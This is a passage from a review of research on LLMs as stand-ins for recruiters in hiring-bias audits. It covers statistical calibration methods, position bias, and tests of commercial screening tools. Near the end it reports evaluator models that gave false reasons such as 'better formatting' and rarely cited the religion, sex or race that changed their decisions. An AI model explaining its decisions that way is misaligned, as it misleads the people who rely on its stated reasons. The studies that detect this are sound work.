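Li Ning, who leads the research team, offers an explanation in the article by Tsinghua University. People's answers vary because their attention wanders and their histories differ, while a thousand answers from one model all come from the same source. The model's answers therefore vary less within each group, which makes small differences between groups easier to see.

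Suppose that average scores for two groups of 200 differ by 0.2 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference equals its standard error and could easily be due to chance. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the same difference is four times its standard error and highly significant, even though the average treatment of the groups hasn't changed. Reporting a callback gap in percentage points avoids part of this problem because the gap isn't divided by the spread, but its significance test still depends on the spread.

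Some of the excess comes from sample size. Cui and colleagues collected one and a half times as many answers from GPT-4 as the original studies had from people, which narrows a confidence interval by about 18% even if GPT-4's answers vary as much as people's. Some of the original studies may also have been too small to detect a real effect. But sample size can't explain all of the mismatch. The size of an effect is harder to reproduce than its direction, and only 19% of GPT-4's confidence intervals contained the effect size found in people. In about half of all cases, the human effect lay below the interval.

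Models may predict people's behavior better when asked to forecast it than when asked to play a participant. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 survey experiments, in which models' predicted effects correlated with the real ones at about 0.85. In the first version of the study by Cui and colleagues, where GPT-4 answered as a participant, the correlation was 0.46. The experiments also differed, so the method may not explain the whole gap, and the forecasts still overstated the effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, reports similarly good predictions from a study in *Nature* led by Ashwini Ashokkumar. Audits of hiring nearly always ask the model to act as the recruiter. If they asked it to forecast how employers treat applicants named Emily and Lakisha instead, its training data might already include the published results.

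### The same model can point both ways

Audits of GPT-3.5-turbo have not consistently found a bias in favour of men. Lippens found no average difference between men and women when ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, scored Flemish applications. An, Huang, Lin and Tai found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured women. In their study, summarised in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), five models scored about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100, with experience, education, skills and names assigned at random.

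GPT-3.5 Turbo gave women 0.45 points more than men. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. Averaged over both sexes, Black candidates were less than a tenth of a point behind White ones, so an audit of race alone would have nearly missed the penalty for Black men and the bonus for Black women. All five models favoured women, and most penalised Black men.

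Differences this small change outcomes only for résumés near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 80, which about 35% of the résumés reached, the pass rate would be 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women than for White men, 1.4 points higher for White women, and 1.4 points lower for Black men. An and colleagues contrast this pattern with earlier field studies of employers, but they had no human raters, so they can't tell how recruiters would have scored the same résumés.

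The direction of GPT-4o-mini's gender bias also changes with the type of decision. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, it advanced women more often than men. But when Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked it for salaries in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, it estimated on average $899 more for the male version of a résumé. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and had five models read them both as a regular recruiter and as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. GPT-3.5 was one of the five models, so it did favour men on pay. Racial differences were less consistent.

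The men's and women's résumés differed in wording as well as name, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Keita and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment on 300 résumés to separate the effect of the wording from that of the name, title and pronouns. With the wording held constant, a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimates of three of the four models when they acted as a regular recruiter, but of only one when they acted as a senior HR expert. Male-coded wording raised the estimates of all four models in both roles. Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap.

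This study also has no human baseline, and it is hard to say what the right one would be. A model that estimates a salary may be predicting what the market pays, and where women are paid less, a lower figure for a woman can be an accurate forecast. A callback, by contrast, is a decision about the applicant. The same model can therefore favour men in its salary estimates and women in its callbacks, or the reverse, without contradiction, so researchers have to compare each output with the matching human decision.

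### Recruiter personas

Researchers can give a model different personalities to imitate the variety among real recruiters. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) did this in *Who Gets the Callback?* with 332,044 advertisements from an Indian government job portal. For each advertisement, the model had to choose between two equally qualified candidates, Mr. X and Ms. X.

Before the researchers added personas, six mid-sized open models chose the woman between 1.4% (Ministral) and 87.3% (Gemma) of the time. A forced choice between equal candidates exaggerates any slight leaning, because a model that always leans a little towards one answer gives that answer every time. For some of the models, the leaning had little to do with gender. When the researchers reversed the order of "Mr." and "Ms." in the prompt, Ministral went from choosing the woman 1.4% of the time to 99.9%. Llama-3.1 only went from 41.0%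 to 41.1%, so the researchers used it for the personas.

Llama-3.1 chose the woman 11% of the time with a disagreeable persona, and more than 95% of the time with a persona that was highly open to experience or with that of Mary Wollstonecraft, the eighteenth-century advocate of women's rights. Some personas made the model refuse more often. With the disagreeable persona, its refusals cited the discrimination involved in the question, and when it did answer, its choices followed occupational stereotypes less closely than they did without a persona.

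Personas do produce variety, but a researcher can get almost any callback rate by choosing which personas to include. To represent a population of recruiters, the personas would have to differ from one another as recruiters do and occur in the same proportions. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi had no recruiters to check this against, and instead compared the model with what employers wrote in job advertisements. About 2% of the advertisements requested a man or a woman. Llama-3.1 complied with 87% of the requests for men and 90% of the requests for women, which is evidence that it follows stated preferences. For unstated preferences, they found only a modest correlation between the words that moved the model towards one sex and the words that Indian employers use when they request that sex.

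### Matching how recruiters weigh a candidate

Two evaluators can have the same callback gap and still disagree about nearly every candidate, because they weigh attributes differently. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy et al., 2026) measured how candidates' attributes affect the ratings given by one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers work at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, and chose this model partly because Malt already uses it. They created 10,800 profiles of software developers from every combination of a set of attributes, paired each profile with 16 project descriptions, and had the model rate the chance of hiring out of 10.

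Too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points, no track record on the platform by 1.2, and the wrong technical skills by 0.7. Asking for less money than the client offered also lowered the score, apparently because the model associated a low rate with inexperience. Female and Arabic names changed the average score by 0.002 points or less, a statistically insignificant difference.

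The near-zero average hid small differences between candidates. An Arabic-named man who fitted the project perfectly scored 0.026 points below a European-named man with the same profile. But the model penalised the Arabic-named man 0.071 points less for lacking experience, so he scored slightly higher than the European-named man when both were inexperienced. Experience therefore raised his score about 3% less. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a stronger résumé helped African-American names nearly 80% less than White ones. The countries, groups and jobs are not comparable, but the contrast suggests that this effect could be much weaker in the model.

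Nobody knows how Malt's own clients would have scored these profiles. Hoffmann and colleagues propose showing recruiters the same invented profiles and promising them real recommendations based on the preferences they express, so that they have a reason to answer honestly. The researchers have not yet run this experiment. Until someone does, their results are useful as a description of a model the platform uses, but they don't show how closely it resembles human clients.

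A model can also fail to distinguish between candidates at all. In *You Are Rejected!*, Fu and Shi (2025) used a 216-question personality test for software engineers. Models first answered it as applicants. Nine models, acting as HR experts, then judged eight of those sets of answers and the company's own answer key. None of the 81 evaluations gave the verdict "Not Recommended". GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended every candidate, while the other seven expressed reservations about the answer key, which is supposed to describe the ideal applicant.

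The leniency is less serious than it sounds, because the applicants were prompted to say what employers want to hear, and a human reader might have liked them too. The finding about the answer key is a more serious problem, but it concerns validity, since the key records what the company wants and not what its recruiters do. The only other human evidence came from two volunteers who took the test, and no recruiter judged any of the answers.

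### College admissions

In admissions, the models differ from human practice in a way that many people would welcome. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) had four small open models act as committee members at 60 named colleges and admit or reject 30,000 invented applicants. The applicants' grades, test scores and family circumstances were related roughly as they are among real American applicants.

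Academic performance strongly affected the models' decisions, as it does those of real committees, but so did signs of hardship. Applicants who qualified for a fee waiver, a mark of low income, had 1.9 to 5.9 times the odds of admission of otherwise similar applicants, depending on the model. At the most selective colleges, among applicants with the strongest records, Gemma admitted 27% of those from the poorest fifth, more than four times its rate for those from the richest fifth.

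Nghiem and colleagues had no human decisions on these profiles, so they compared the models' decisions with real college admissions. Low-income and first-generation students tend to be at a disadvantage in real admissions, but the models favored them. Real decisions also reflect essays, recommendations and family connections, which the invented profiles lacked, so the comparison can show that the outcomes differ but not that an admissions officer would have decided any given case differently. The models' admission rates were also unrealistic. Mistral admitted more than 40% of applicants at colleges that accept fewer than 15%, and Llama rejected nearly everyone until the researchers asked it for a short justification, which made its rates realistic.

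The other substitute was the College Board's guidance on holistic review, under which readers should judge achievements in light of an applicant's circumstances. The models' support for disadvantaged applicants fits that guidance, but their weak support for strong applicants without hardship does not. However, the guidance describes how committees should decide. A model that followed it perfectly would poorly simulate a committee that doesn't, and a study that used the model to look for bias against poorer applicants could miss that bias entirely.

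## When can simulated decisions replace human ones in an estimate of bias?

Suppose a model's callback gap matches that of human recruiters on one set of job postings, as GPT-3.5-turbo's did for race. A researcher might then run the model on occupations and groups that no field experiment has covered, and report its gaps as estimates of the human ones. Hullman and colleagues call this approach validate-then-simulate. They accept it for exploratory research, where researchers look for ideas worth testing, but not for confirmatory research, where they test a hypothesis about people and have to state how uncertain the answer is.

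Researchers often justify simulating people with a model by showing that it responds as people do. Some have shown that models play trust games much as people do and concluded that models can help to study human trust more broadly. Others have relied on judges who could not tell a model's answers from a person's. Such evidence covers only the cases someone checked, but researchers want to use the model in cases nobody has checked. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies, only one of which tested a model's predictions on new scenarios.

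The alternative, statistical calibration, always requires some human decisions. Recruiters judge a random sample of the same applications, and the researcher measures the model's error on that sample and uses it to correct the model's estimate for the rest. To explain when this is necessary, Hullman and colleagues draw on *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024), which works out what must be true for a model's answers to replace a human measurement without correction.

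### Two conditions for plain substitution

The first condition is that the test material was not in the model's training data. If it was, the model may match people on the test cases from memory and do worse on new ones. Ludwig and colleagues tested for this with descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress. When they gave GPT-4o the first half of each description, it completed 344 word for word. Telling it to ignore anything later than the bill's introduction only reduced this to 330, so a prompt can't be relied on to stop a model from using memorized text.

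GPT-4o also correctly predicted whether a bill passed the House in 91.2% of cases, which Ludwig and colleagues attribute to leakage too. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 7.4% of the bills passed, so always predicting failure would have been right 92.6% of the time.

Leakage is likely in hiring audits, since the names and results of the 2004 experiment have been in print for two decades. A researcher can avoid it by testing an open model on applications written after its release, or by using confidential files that never appeared online. Alternatively, the researcher can list every combination of posting, résumé and name in the study and draw the test cases from the list at random. Memorised cases are then about as common in the test as in the full list, so the match between simulated and human decisions measured in the test holds for the list, though not beyond it.

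The second condition is that the model's errors, whatever their size, leave the estimated quantity unchanged. Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model can safely replace the human measurement in every possible estimate only if it reproduces that measurement exactly. For a single estimate, the model can make some errors, but which ones are acceptable depends on what the researcher is estimating.

### Why a callback gap is a hard case

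Let Y be a recruiter's decision on an application, 1 for a callback and 0 for a rejection. Let e be the model's error, its own decision minus Y. Let Z be 1 if the application has a White name and 0 if it has a Black one. The human callback gap is the slope in a regression of Y on Z. If the researcher puts the model's decisions, Y + e, in place of Y, the slope becomes

estimated gap = human gap + Cov(Z, e) / Var(Z)

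With two groups this simplifies. If a share p of the applications have White names, Var(Z) is p(1 − p), and Cov(Z, e) is p(1 − p) times the difference between the groups' mean errors. The p(1 − p) cancels, which leaves

estimated gap − human gap = mean error for White names − mean error for Black names

GPT-3.5-turbo accepted nearly everyone but still produced almost exactly the same racial gap as the employers, because an error that affects both groups equally does not change the difference between them.

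A very accurate model can still get the gap between groups wrong. Suppose recruiters assess 1,000 pairs of candidates and accept White-named candidates 2 percentage points more often than Black-named ones. A model agrees with them on 1,980 of the 2,000 decisions, and in the other 20 it accepts Black-named candidates whom the recruiters rejected. The model is 99% accurate, but its gap is zero, so a researcher relying on it would report that recruiters treat the groups equally. In a paired audit, an error rate of r can move the gap by up to 2r in either direction, so the gap from a model known only to be 90% accurate could be off by up to 20 percentage points.

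Estimates can also be unreliable outside that worst case. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Hullman and colleagues, citing a later version of this work, put the bias at roughly 30%.

Egami and colleagues found the same problem in real data. A language model correctly classified 77.6% of the texts in one dataset as misinformation or not. But its estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9 percentage points, and its confidence intervals contained the true share less than 1% of the time. Adding expert labels for 100 texts reduced the bias to about zero, and the intervals then contained the true share 96% of the time.

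Hullman and colleagues describe a result by Perkowski, who shows that a model can recover the effect of a treatment if its errors don't favour one condition of the experiment over the other. That assumption might be plausible in a study of two wordings of a donation appeal. In a hiring audit, the two conditions are the applicants' names, so researchers would have to assume that the model is exactly as biased as the recruiters, whose bias the study is meant to measure.

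There is also reason to expect this assumption to fail. If developers train models to be careful about race and sex, the models' errors will tend to correlate with Z. The fourteen models tested by Gao and colleagues produced widely different racial gaps on the same postings. Recruiters have only one average gap on those postings, so most of the models' gaps must be wrong.

The choice of prompt can affect an estimate as much as the choice of model. Ludwig and colleagues had five models label news headlines about companies as good or bad news, using nine prompts for each model, and related the labels to later stock returns. Changing only the model or the prompt changed the size of the estimated relationship and sometimes its sign. Without human labels, researchers can't tell which estimate is right, and a researcher who wants a particular result can keep trying prompts until one produces it.

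### A calibration with invented numbers

The best-known form of calibration is prediction-powered inference (PPI), from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It combines a large set of cases that only a model has judged with a small set that both the model and people have judged. The numbers in the following example are invented.

| | Pairs | Recruiters' gap (points) | Model's gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
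| Judged by the model only | 20,000 | unknown | −0.7 |
| Judged by recruiters and the model | 2,000 | +1.8 | −0.5 |

On the 2,000 shared pairs, the model's gap is too low by 1.8 − (−0.5) = 2.3 points. Adding this correction to its gap on the other 20,000 pairs gives −0.7 + 2.3 = +1.6 points. The correction changes the estimate from a slight preference for Black names to a preference for White names.

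The same calculation can start from the recruiters' gap on the shared pairs, which was 1.8 points. The model's gap was 0.2 points lower on the large set than on the shared pairs, so the shared pairs may by chance have favoured White names slightly more than usual. Subtracting that 0.2 from the recruiters' gap gives 1.6 points.

The correction doesn't assume that the model is accurate or even that its gap has the right sign. Another model or prompt would need a different correction, but the corrected estimates would all aim at the recruiters' gap, so there is much less to gain from trying prompts. Ludwig and colleagues describe the equivalent correction for regressions. (Their printed formula adds the estimated bias, but their instructions are to subtract it, which is right when the error is the model's label minus the human one.)

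They tested the correction on the bills from Congress, whose topics trained annotators had already coded. Each trial used a model's labels for 5,000 bills and the human labels for 250 of them. Most of the uncorrected estimates were substantially biased, while the corrected ones were close to unbiased and their confidence intervals had about the right coverage. Results were similar with 125 human labels.

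### What sets the standard error

Removing bias is only half of the job, because the corrected estimate also has to be precise enough to use. For each pair, let D be the recruiters' decision on the White-named application minus their decision on the Black-named one, so that D is 1, 0 or −1. Let G be the same difference for the model. With n shared pairs and N pairs judged only by the model, the variance given by Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, becomes

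Var(G) / N + Var(D − G) / n

The first part shrinks as the model judges more pairs, which costs almost nothing. The second part depends on how many pairs recruiters have judged and how often the model's difference does not match theirs, and having the model judge more pairs does not reduce it.

Suppose the recruiters favour one candidate over the other in 200 of the 2,000 shared pairs, the White-named candidate in 118 and the Black-named candidate in 82. The model favours one candidate in 120 pairs, the White-named candidate in 55 and the Black-named candidate in 65. In 39 pairs, both the recruiters and the model favour one candidate, and in 35 of those they favour the same one.

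The recruiters' decisions alone give a gap of 1.8 points, with a standard error of 0.71 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.2. The corrected estimate is 1.6 points, with a standard error of 0.82 and an interval from about 0 to 3.2. Adding the 20,000 pairs made the estimate less precise because the model's disagreements with the recruiters add more noise than the large sample removes.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ, on the model's contribution. The estimate becomes 1.8 + λ × (−0.7 − (−0.5)), where λ = 1 gives the plain correction and λ = 0 leaves the model out. The best weight in the example is about 0.24, which gives an estimate of 1.75 and a standard error of 0.69. That standard error is lower than with the recruiters alone, but about 77 more pairs judged by recruiters would have reduced it as much as the 20,000 simulated pairs did.

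The reduction in human data is small because the correlation between D and G is only about 0.2. Chen and colleagues show that when the model judges far more cases than people do, the best weight reduces the human data needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of this correlation. The reduction is about 4% at a correlation of 0.2, 25% at 0.5, and about 50% at 0.7.

The differences between a model's paired decisions can correlate weakly with those of recruiters even if the model agrees with the recruiters about nearly every candidate. Both applications in a pair have the same qualifications, so agreement about who is qualified cancels out when one decision is subtracted from the other. In the example, the model and the recruiters could agree on as many as 94% of single decisions. Chen and colleagues point out that, in general, the correlation of paired differences can be much higher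 or lower than the correlation of the answers themselves. Someone planning a bias study should therefore measure the correlation of paired differences in a pilot and not infer it from overall agreement.

Studies of human behaviour so far suggest that model predictions can modestly reduce the amount of human data needed. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) treats a model's predictions as "potentially informative observations" and human subjects as the gold standard. According to Hullman and colleagues, adding 100,000 predictions to that study's 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas gave a result at best as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have given. Another team gained up to 14% on two large surveys.

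Better models may raise these figures, but even the best possible model could predict only part of people's behaviour because that behaviour is noisy, as Hullman explains in the blog post *Validating language models as study participants* (2025). Labels for texts are usually less noisy, because researchers have already worked to make annotators agree. The gains that Ludwig and colleagues found with bills therefore probably overstate what is possible in hiring, where two recruiters may disagree about the same résumé.

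An apparent gain from adding simulated decisions can also be false. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that if researchers choose the weight λ on the same small human sample that they use for the estimate, then calculate the standard error as if λ had been fixed in advance, the usual large-pool formula will always indicate an improvement over human data alone, even if the model's answers are useless. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the human sample and using one part to choose λ for the other.

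*Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) extends PPI to cases where the relationship between human and model answers isn't linear. That could help with bunched scores like those Lippens got from ChatGPT. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) uses calibration to test the model. If the model's answers contain information about how people respond to a treatment, adding them to a small human sample should give a better estimate than that sample alone. For a bias study, this is a better measure of fidelity than the share of matching decisions, because it counts only agreement that improves the estimate.

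### Passing a test once and then using the model alone

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes that researchers use human participants to calibrate a model, then run an equivalence test to check whether the human and model effects differ by less than a margin set in advance. If the model passes, researchers could use it to estimate group averages and the differences between them on a large scale. The proposal excludes claims about how individual answers are distributed, and safety-critical claims that lack independent human validation.

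This is stricter than validate-then-simulate, and it could work for large effects. For callback gaps, the test would need a very large number of human decisions. A margin of half a point seems reasonable when the gap is about 2 points. With that margin and the split rates in the invented example, recruiters would have to judge about 44,000 pairs to give the model an 80% chance of passing, even if its true gap were identical to theirs. That many decisions would put the standard error of the recruiters' own gap at about 0.15 points, which is precise enough to make the model unnecessary.

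### Where the human decisions come from

Calibration requires human and model decisions on the same applications, or at least on random samples from the same set, so the published field experiments can't simply serve as the human sample. If a researcher shifted each of the fourteen models' average gaps to match the employers' gap of 2.1 points, every corrected estimate would be 2.1 points, which was already known. Model decisions add information only when they cover cases like those the humans judged, but many more of them.

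For the same reason, a correction based on recruiters' decisions about clerical jobs can't be applied to nursing jobs. However, design-based supervised learning, the method of Egami and colleagues, lets researchers choose some cases more often than others as long as they know each case's chance of selection and no chance is zero. For example, they could send recruiters a larger share of the pairs in which the model decides differently on the two applicants, and give each of those pairs less weight in the correction.

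A recruiter who sees the same résumé under two names will notice. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes a method that avoids this problem. Each person sees one randomly chosen version, while the model judges both. The researcher takes the model's average gap between White-named and Black-named versions of the extra applications, then corrects it using the model's mean error for each group on the applications that recruiters saw.

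In their invented example, adding 1,000 simulated cases to 200 human answers lowers the standard error from 0.133 to 0.096. They built the example so that the predictions track people's answers closely, with correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Even then, the best split they find for a $5,000 budget, at $5 per human answer and one cent per prediction, spends $4,850 on human answers.

Paid recruiters also know they are in a study and may hide a preference they would act on at work. Calibration can't correct for this, because it moves the model's estimate towards whatever the human sample measured. If the recruiters hid a preference, the corrected gap reflects how they behaved in the study rather than how they behave at work. The most convincing human sample would be decisions from real screening, which employers rarely share.

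Hullman and colleagues also question whether calibration is worthwhile, because once a researcher has enough human decisions to estimate the model's bias reliably, those decisions may already answer the question. In the invented example, the human decisions did answer it. Calibration makes most sense when human decisions are expensive, the model's paired differences track the human ones well, and a slightly narrower interval would change the conclusion.

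### Exploratory use

A researcher who only wants to decide what to study next can accept much weaker evidence. In what Hullman and colleagues call simulate-then-validate, the researcher simulates many possible studies with a model, then runs the most promising ones with people. For a hiring audit, the researcher might use the model to find names that readers misinterpret, to catch a posting that makes every applicant look unqualified, or to pick ten occupations out of fifty for a study with recruiters. If the model is wrong, the researcher usually wastes a study rather than making a false claim about recruiters.

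The model still has to identify real effects better than guessing would, and statistical significance in its simulated decisions is a poor way to identify them. Suppose 10 out of 100 résumé details affect recruiters' decisions. At roughly the rates Cui and colleagues found, the model would show a significant effect for about 8 of those 10 and about 61 of the other 90. Only about 12% of the details with a significant effect in the model would affect recruiters, compared with 10% if the researcher picked details at random. The true share may be somewhat higher if some of the original human studies missed real effects.

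Ranking the details by the size of their effect may work better, but Hullman and colleagues warn that the ranking will be less informative than it looks. In one set of simulated social interactions, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects. The two it missed were among the smaller ones, and racial callback gaps are also small. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish their simulations' predictions alongside the human results, so that others can learn how far to trust such rankings in each field.

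Missing a real effect is a more serious risk for research on bias. Most recent models in the audit by Gao and colleagues favour Black-named and female candidates or show no gap. If researchers use these models to choose which jobs to study, they may never test the jobs in which recruiters discriminate against these groups, and no later human study would correct the mistake. Researchers can reduce this risk by including some cases in the human study that the model did not select.

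Hullman and colleagues also suggest a use that doesn't require the model to resemble recruiters, because the researcher supplies the assumptions about them. The model only writes a program that generates artificial decisions with a gap of 1, 2 or 3 percentage points and different numbers of split pairs. The researcher then checks whether the planned analysis would detect each gap. With 10% of pairs split, for example, it takes nearly 2,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2 percentage points.

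### When the model is itself under test

No correction is needed if the question is how an employer's own LLM evaluator treats applicants. The evaluator's decisions are then the ones being studied, so e is zero for every application.

Ludwig and colleagues note that if researchers define the object of study as whatever GPT-4o produces with a given prompt, using its output directly is valid by definition. They are wary of this definition because most researchers care about something beyond the model, and they ask what anyone has learned if 60% of models and prompts support one conclusion and 40% the opposite. That is a good objection to a study that claims to describe recruiters. It is much weaker against an audit of a deployed tool, because the tool uses one model and one prompt at a time, and an applicant's chances depend on that combination.

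Ordinary sampling error remains, and leakage can still make the result misleading. A model that has learned to treat the famous audit names with care may pass a test that uses them and still treat other applicants unequally. The result can also go out of date. Ludwig and colleagues cite work by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, who sent the same prompts to GPT-4o every month and got results that changed, although OpenAI had announced no change to the model. An employer who relies on such a service would have to repeat the audit even if the firm had not changed its prompt.

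## What errors does the LLM evaluator add of its own?

To test whether an LLM evaluator can identify good applicants, researchers need pairs of applications in which one candidate is plainly better. Agreement with recruiters doesn't show this ability, because recruiters can be wrong too.

### Does the evaluator pick the stronger candidate?

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds such pairs from 186 job advertisements on the recruitment platform Greenhouse. The researchers used an LLM to sort the demands in each advertisement into required and preferred qualifications. An LLM then wrote a base résumé that met all the requirements and none of the preferences. The researchers added one, two or three preferred qualifications to this résumé to create a stronger candidate, and removed one, two or three required qualifications from it to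 create a weaker one.

Suppose an office job requires a diploma, experience and spreadsheet skills, and lists a second language as a plus. The base candidate meets the three requirements, the stronger candidate also speaks French, and the weaker candidate can't use a spreadsheet. The stronger candidate has everything the base candidate has and more, so the ranking doesn't depend on how much weight anyone gives to French.

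The evaluator saw two résumés in random order and could pick one or abstain. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 96% of pairs, the best result among nine models. It was right 99% of the time when the résumés differed by three qualifications. When they differed by one, it was right about 90% of the time and GPT-4o-mini only about 55%. The nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger and newer models generally did better in this test, so current ones probably make fewer of these mistakes.

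For the median model, 93% of errors were abstentions and only 7% were choices of the weaker candidate. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, picked the better software engineer in 72% of pairs and abstained in 26%, so it preferred the worse one in only about 2%. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, with wrong choices making up about two thirds of its errors. An abstention does little harm to the better candidate if a person then reads both files, but if the software has to produce a ranking, something else must break the tie.

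Real applicants are harder to compare, because one may have the better degree and the other more experience. Castleman and colleagues therefore describe success on their test as necessary for validity but not sufficient. When they repeated it with anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit, the models picked the better candidate 9 percentage points less often on average and abstained 10 points more often. LLMs wrote the original résumés and can make mistakes, so the researchers checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four. They also used two models to write the résumés, partly because an evaluator may favour its own writing.

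When two candidates are equally qualified, the right answer is to abstain. Castleman and colleagues reworded a base résumé without changing its qualifications and gave the two versions different signals of race and sex. Most models picked a candidate in more than 10% of these pairs. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained 99% of the time and GPT-5 98%, but Gemma 3 12B abstained only 37% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 18%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 96% because it tends to abstain, which also made it do badly when one candidate was more qualified. An evaluator that always abstained would get every equal pair right and every unequal pair wrong, so researchers need to report both results.

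When the models had to choose between equally strong candidates, they generally picked White men least often, though GPT-5 treated the groups almost alike. An evaluator that is good at recognising the stronger candidate can therefore still use race or sex to decide between equals.

An LLM evaluator's explanations may not reveal its biases. Some models in the study described two candidates as equally qualified and then cited "better formatting" as the reason for choosing one, although the résumés had similar formats. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such hidden reasons systematically. It used LLMs to suggest features of an application that might sway a decision, write versions with and without each feature, and check whether the evaluator cited it. When Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a loan officer, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7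 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In hiring, each of seven models favoured women, Black applicants or both by about 3 to 5 points in at least one version of the test, mostly without citing sex or race. Researchers therefore can't rule out bias by reading an evaluator's explanations. They have to change the application and see whether the decision changes.

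### Position bias

When an evaluator chooses between two similar candidates, the order of their files can affect the choice. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) tested this with 22 models and 700 job descriptions from 70 occupations. For each job, he gave the model two CVs from the right occupation, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was more suitable. He then swapped the names and asked again.

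The models chose the woman in 56.9% of cases and the first candidate listed in 63.5%. All 22 favoured women, and 21 favoured whoever was listed first.

Swapping the candidates' order separates a preference for position from a preference for gender, because the woman comes first in one presentation and second in the other. A model that responds only to position picks the first candidate both times, so it picks one woman and one man and adds nothing to the gender gap, while one that responds only to gender picks the woman once in each position and so doesn't affect the position gap.

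A model that judges one CV to be better picks that CV both times, so it again chooses one man and one woman. Because the CV stays in the same place, a difference in quality can look like position bias within a single pair, and this effect averages out only over many pairs. To separate the influences of gender, position and CV quality within a pair, a researcher needs four presentations, with the CVs in both orders under both assignments of names.

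Rozado's two percentages also show how badly an unbalanced study could go wrong. Let f be the share of cases the woman wins when listed first, and s the share she wins when listed second. Then (f + s) / 2 = 56.9% and (f + 100% − s) / 2 = 63.5%, which gives f = 70.4% and s = 43.4%. With the same models and CVs, a study would have found a large preference for women if it always listed the woman first, and a preference for men if it always listed the man first.

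When the models rated each CV separately from 1 to 10, the gender difference almost disappeared. Women scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on average, and no single model showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Rozado argues that biases can stay hidden when a model sees one CV at a time. The forced choice between CVs may instead have exaggerated a tiny leaning. The right format for a bias study depends on whether the target compares candidates or scores them one by one.

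When the labels "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" replaced the candidates' names, the models still favored one label, choosing Candidate A 52.3% of the time. They chose men and women equally often only after Rozado alternated the labels between the two genders.

Researchers can't correct for position bias with a fixed adjustment, because the direction of the bias varies. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four newer open models, and all four picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it was presented second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it was presented first. In groups of four, the strongest résumé did best when it was presented last.

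Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five recent models rank groups of four applicants and found a small advantage for the first one listed. Coming first was worth 0.11 places on average, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, but the difference between the two effects is not statistically clear. In this preregistered audit, an applicant's place in the list mattered about as much as their name, and the researchers detected no effect from the choice between rating and ranking.

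Vohra and Ravikiran's models could also declare ties. The models tied four applications every time when the texts differed only in the names, only in a hobby or only in a neighbourhood. Castleman and colleagues found that models abstained much less often, but their study used older models and reworded the equal résumés, so the evaluator had to recognise the same qualifications in different words. An audit can't measure a preference for any name if every group ends in a tie. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore took their ranking results from groups whose applicants differed in quality. Across those groups, they made sure that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position.

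### Different scores for the same CV

Position bias is systematic, so a balanced design can cancel it. Evaluators can also give different answers to the same question. In early 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment products, Talenteria and Manatal. According to its *Technical Annex* (2026), staff opened free trial accounts as an employer and posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. One staff member then applied to all ten legal jobs with the same CV, and another did the same for the technologist jobs.

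Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports that a single CV scored between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10 on Talenteria. Scores also varied when staff sent the same CV to one advertisement ten times, so the variation did not come from differences between listings. On Manatal, one technologist CV received both 55% and 78%. In Talenteria's video interviews with an AI interviewer, the same scripted answers for the legal job scored between 4.9 and 6.0.

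Employers on Talenteria can set a score below which the software rejects applicants automatically. Privacy International set it at 6, which falls within the range of 5.5 to 7.23, so the same applicant could pass on one attempt and fail on another. The software also applied the cutoff unreliably. Several technologist applications scored 2.83, but it rejected only two of them.

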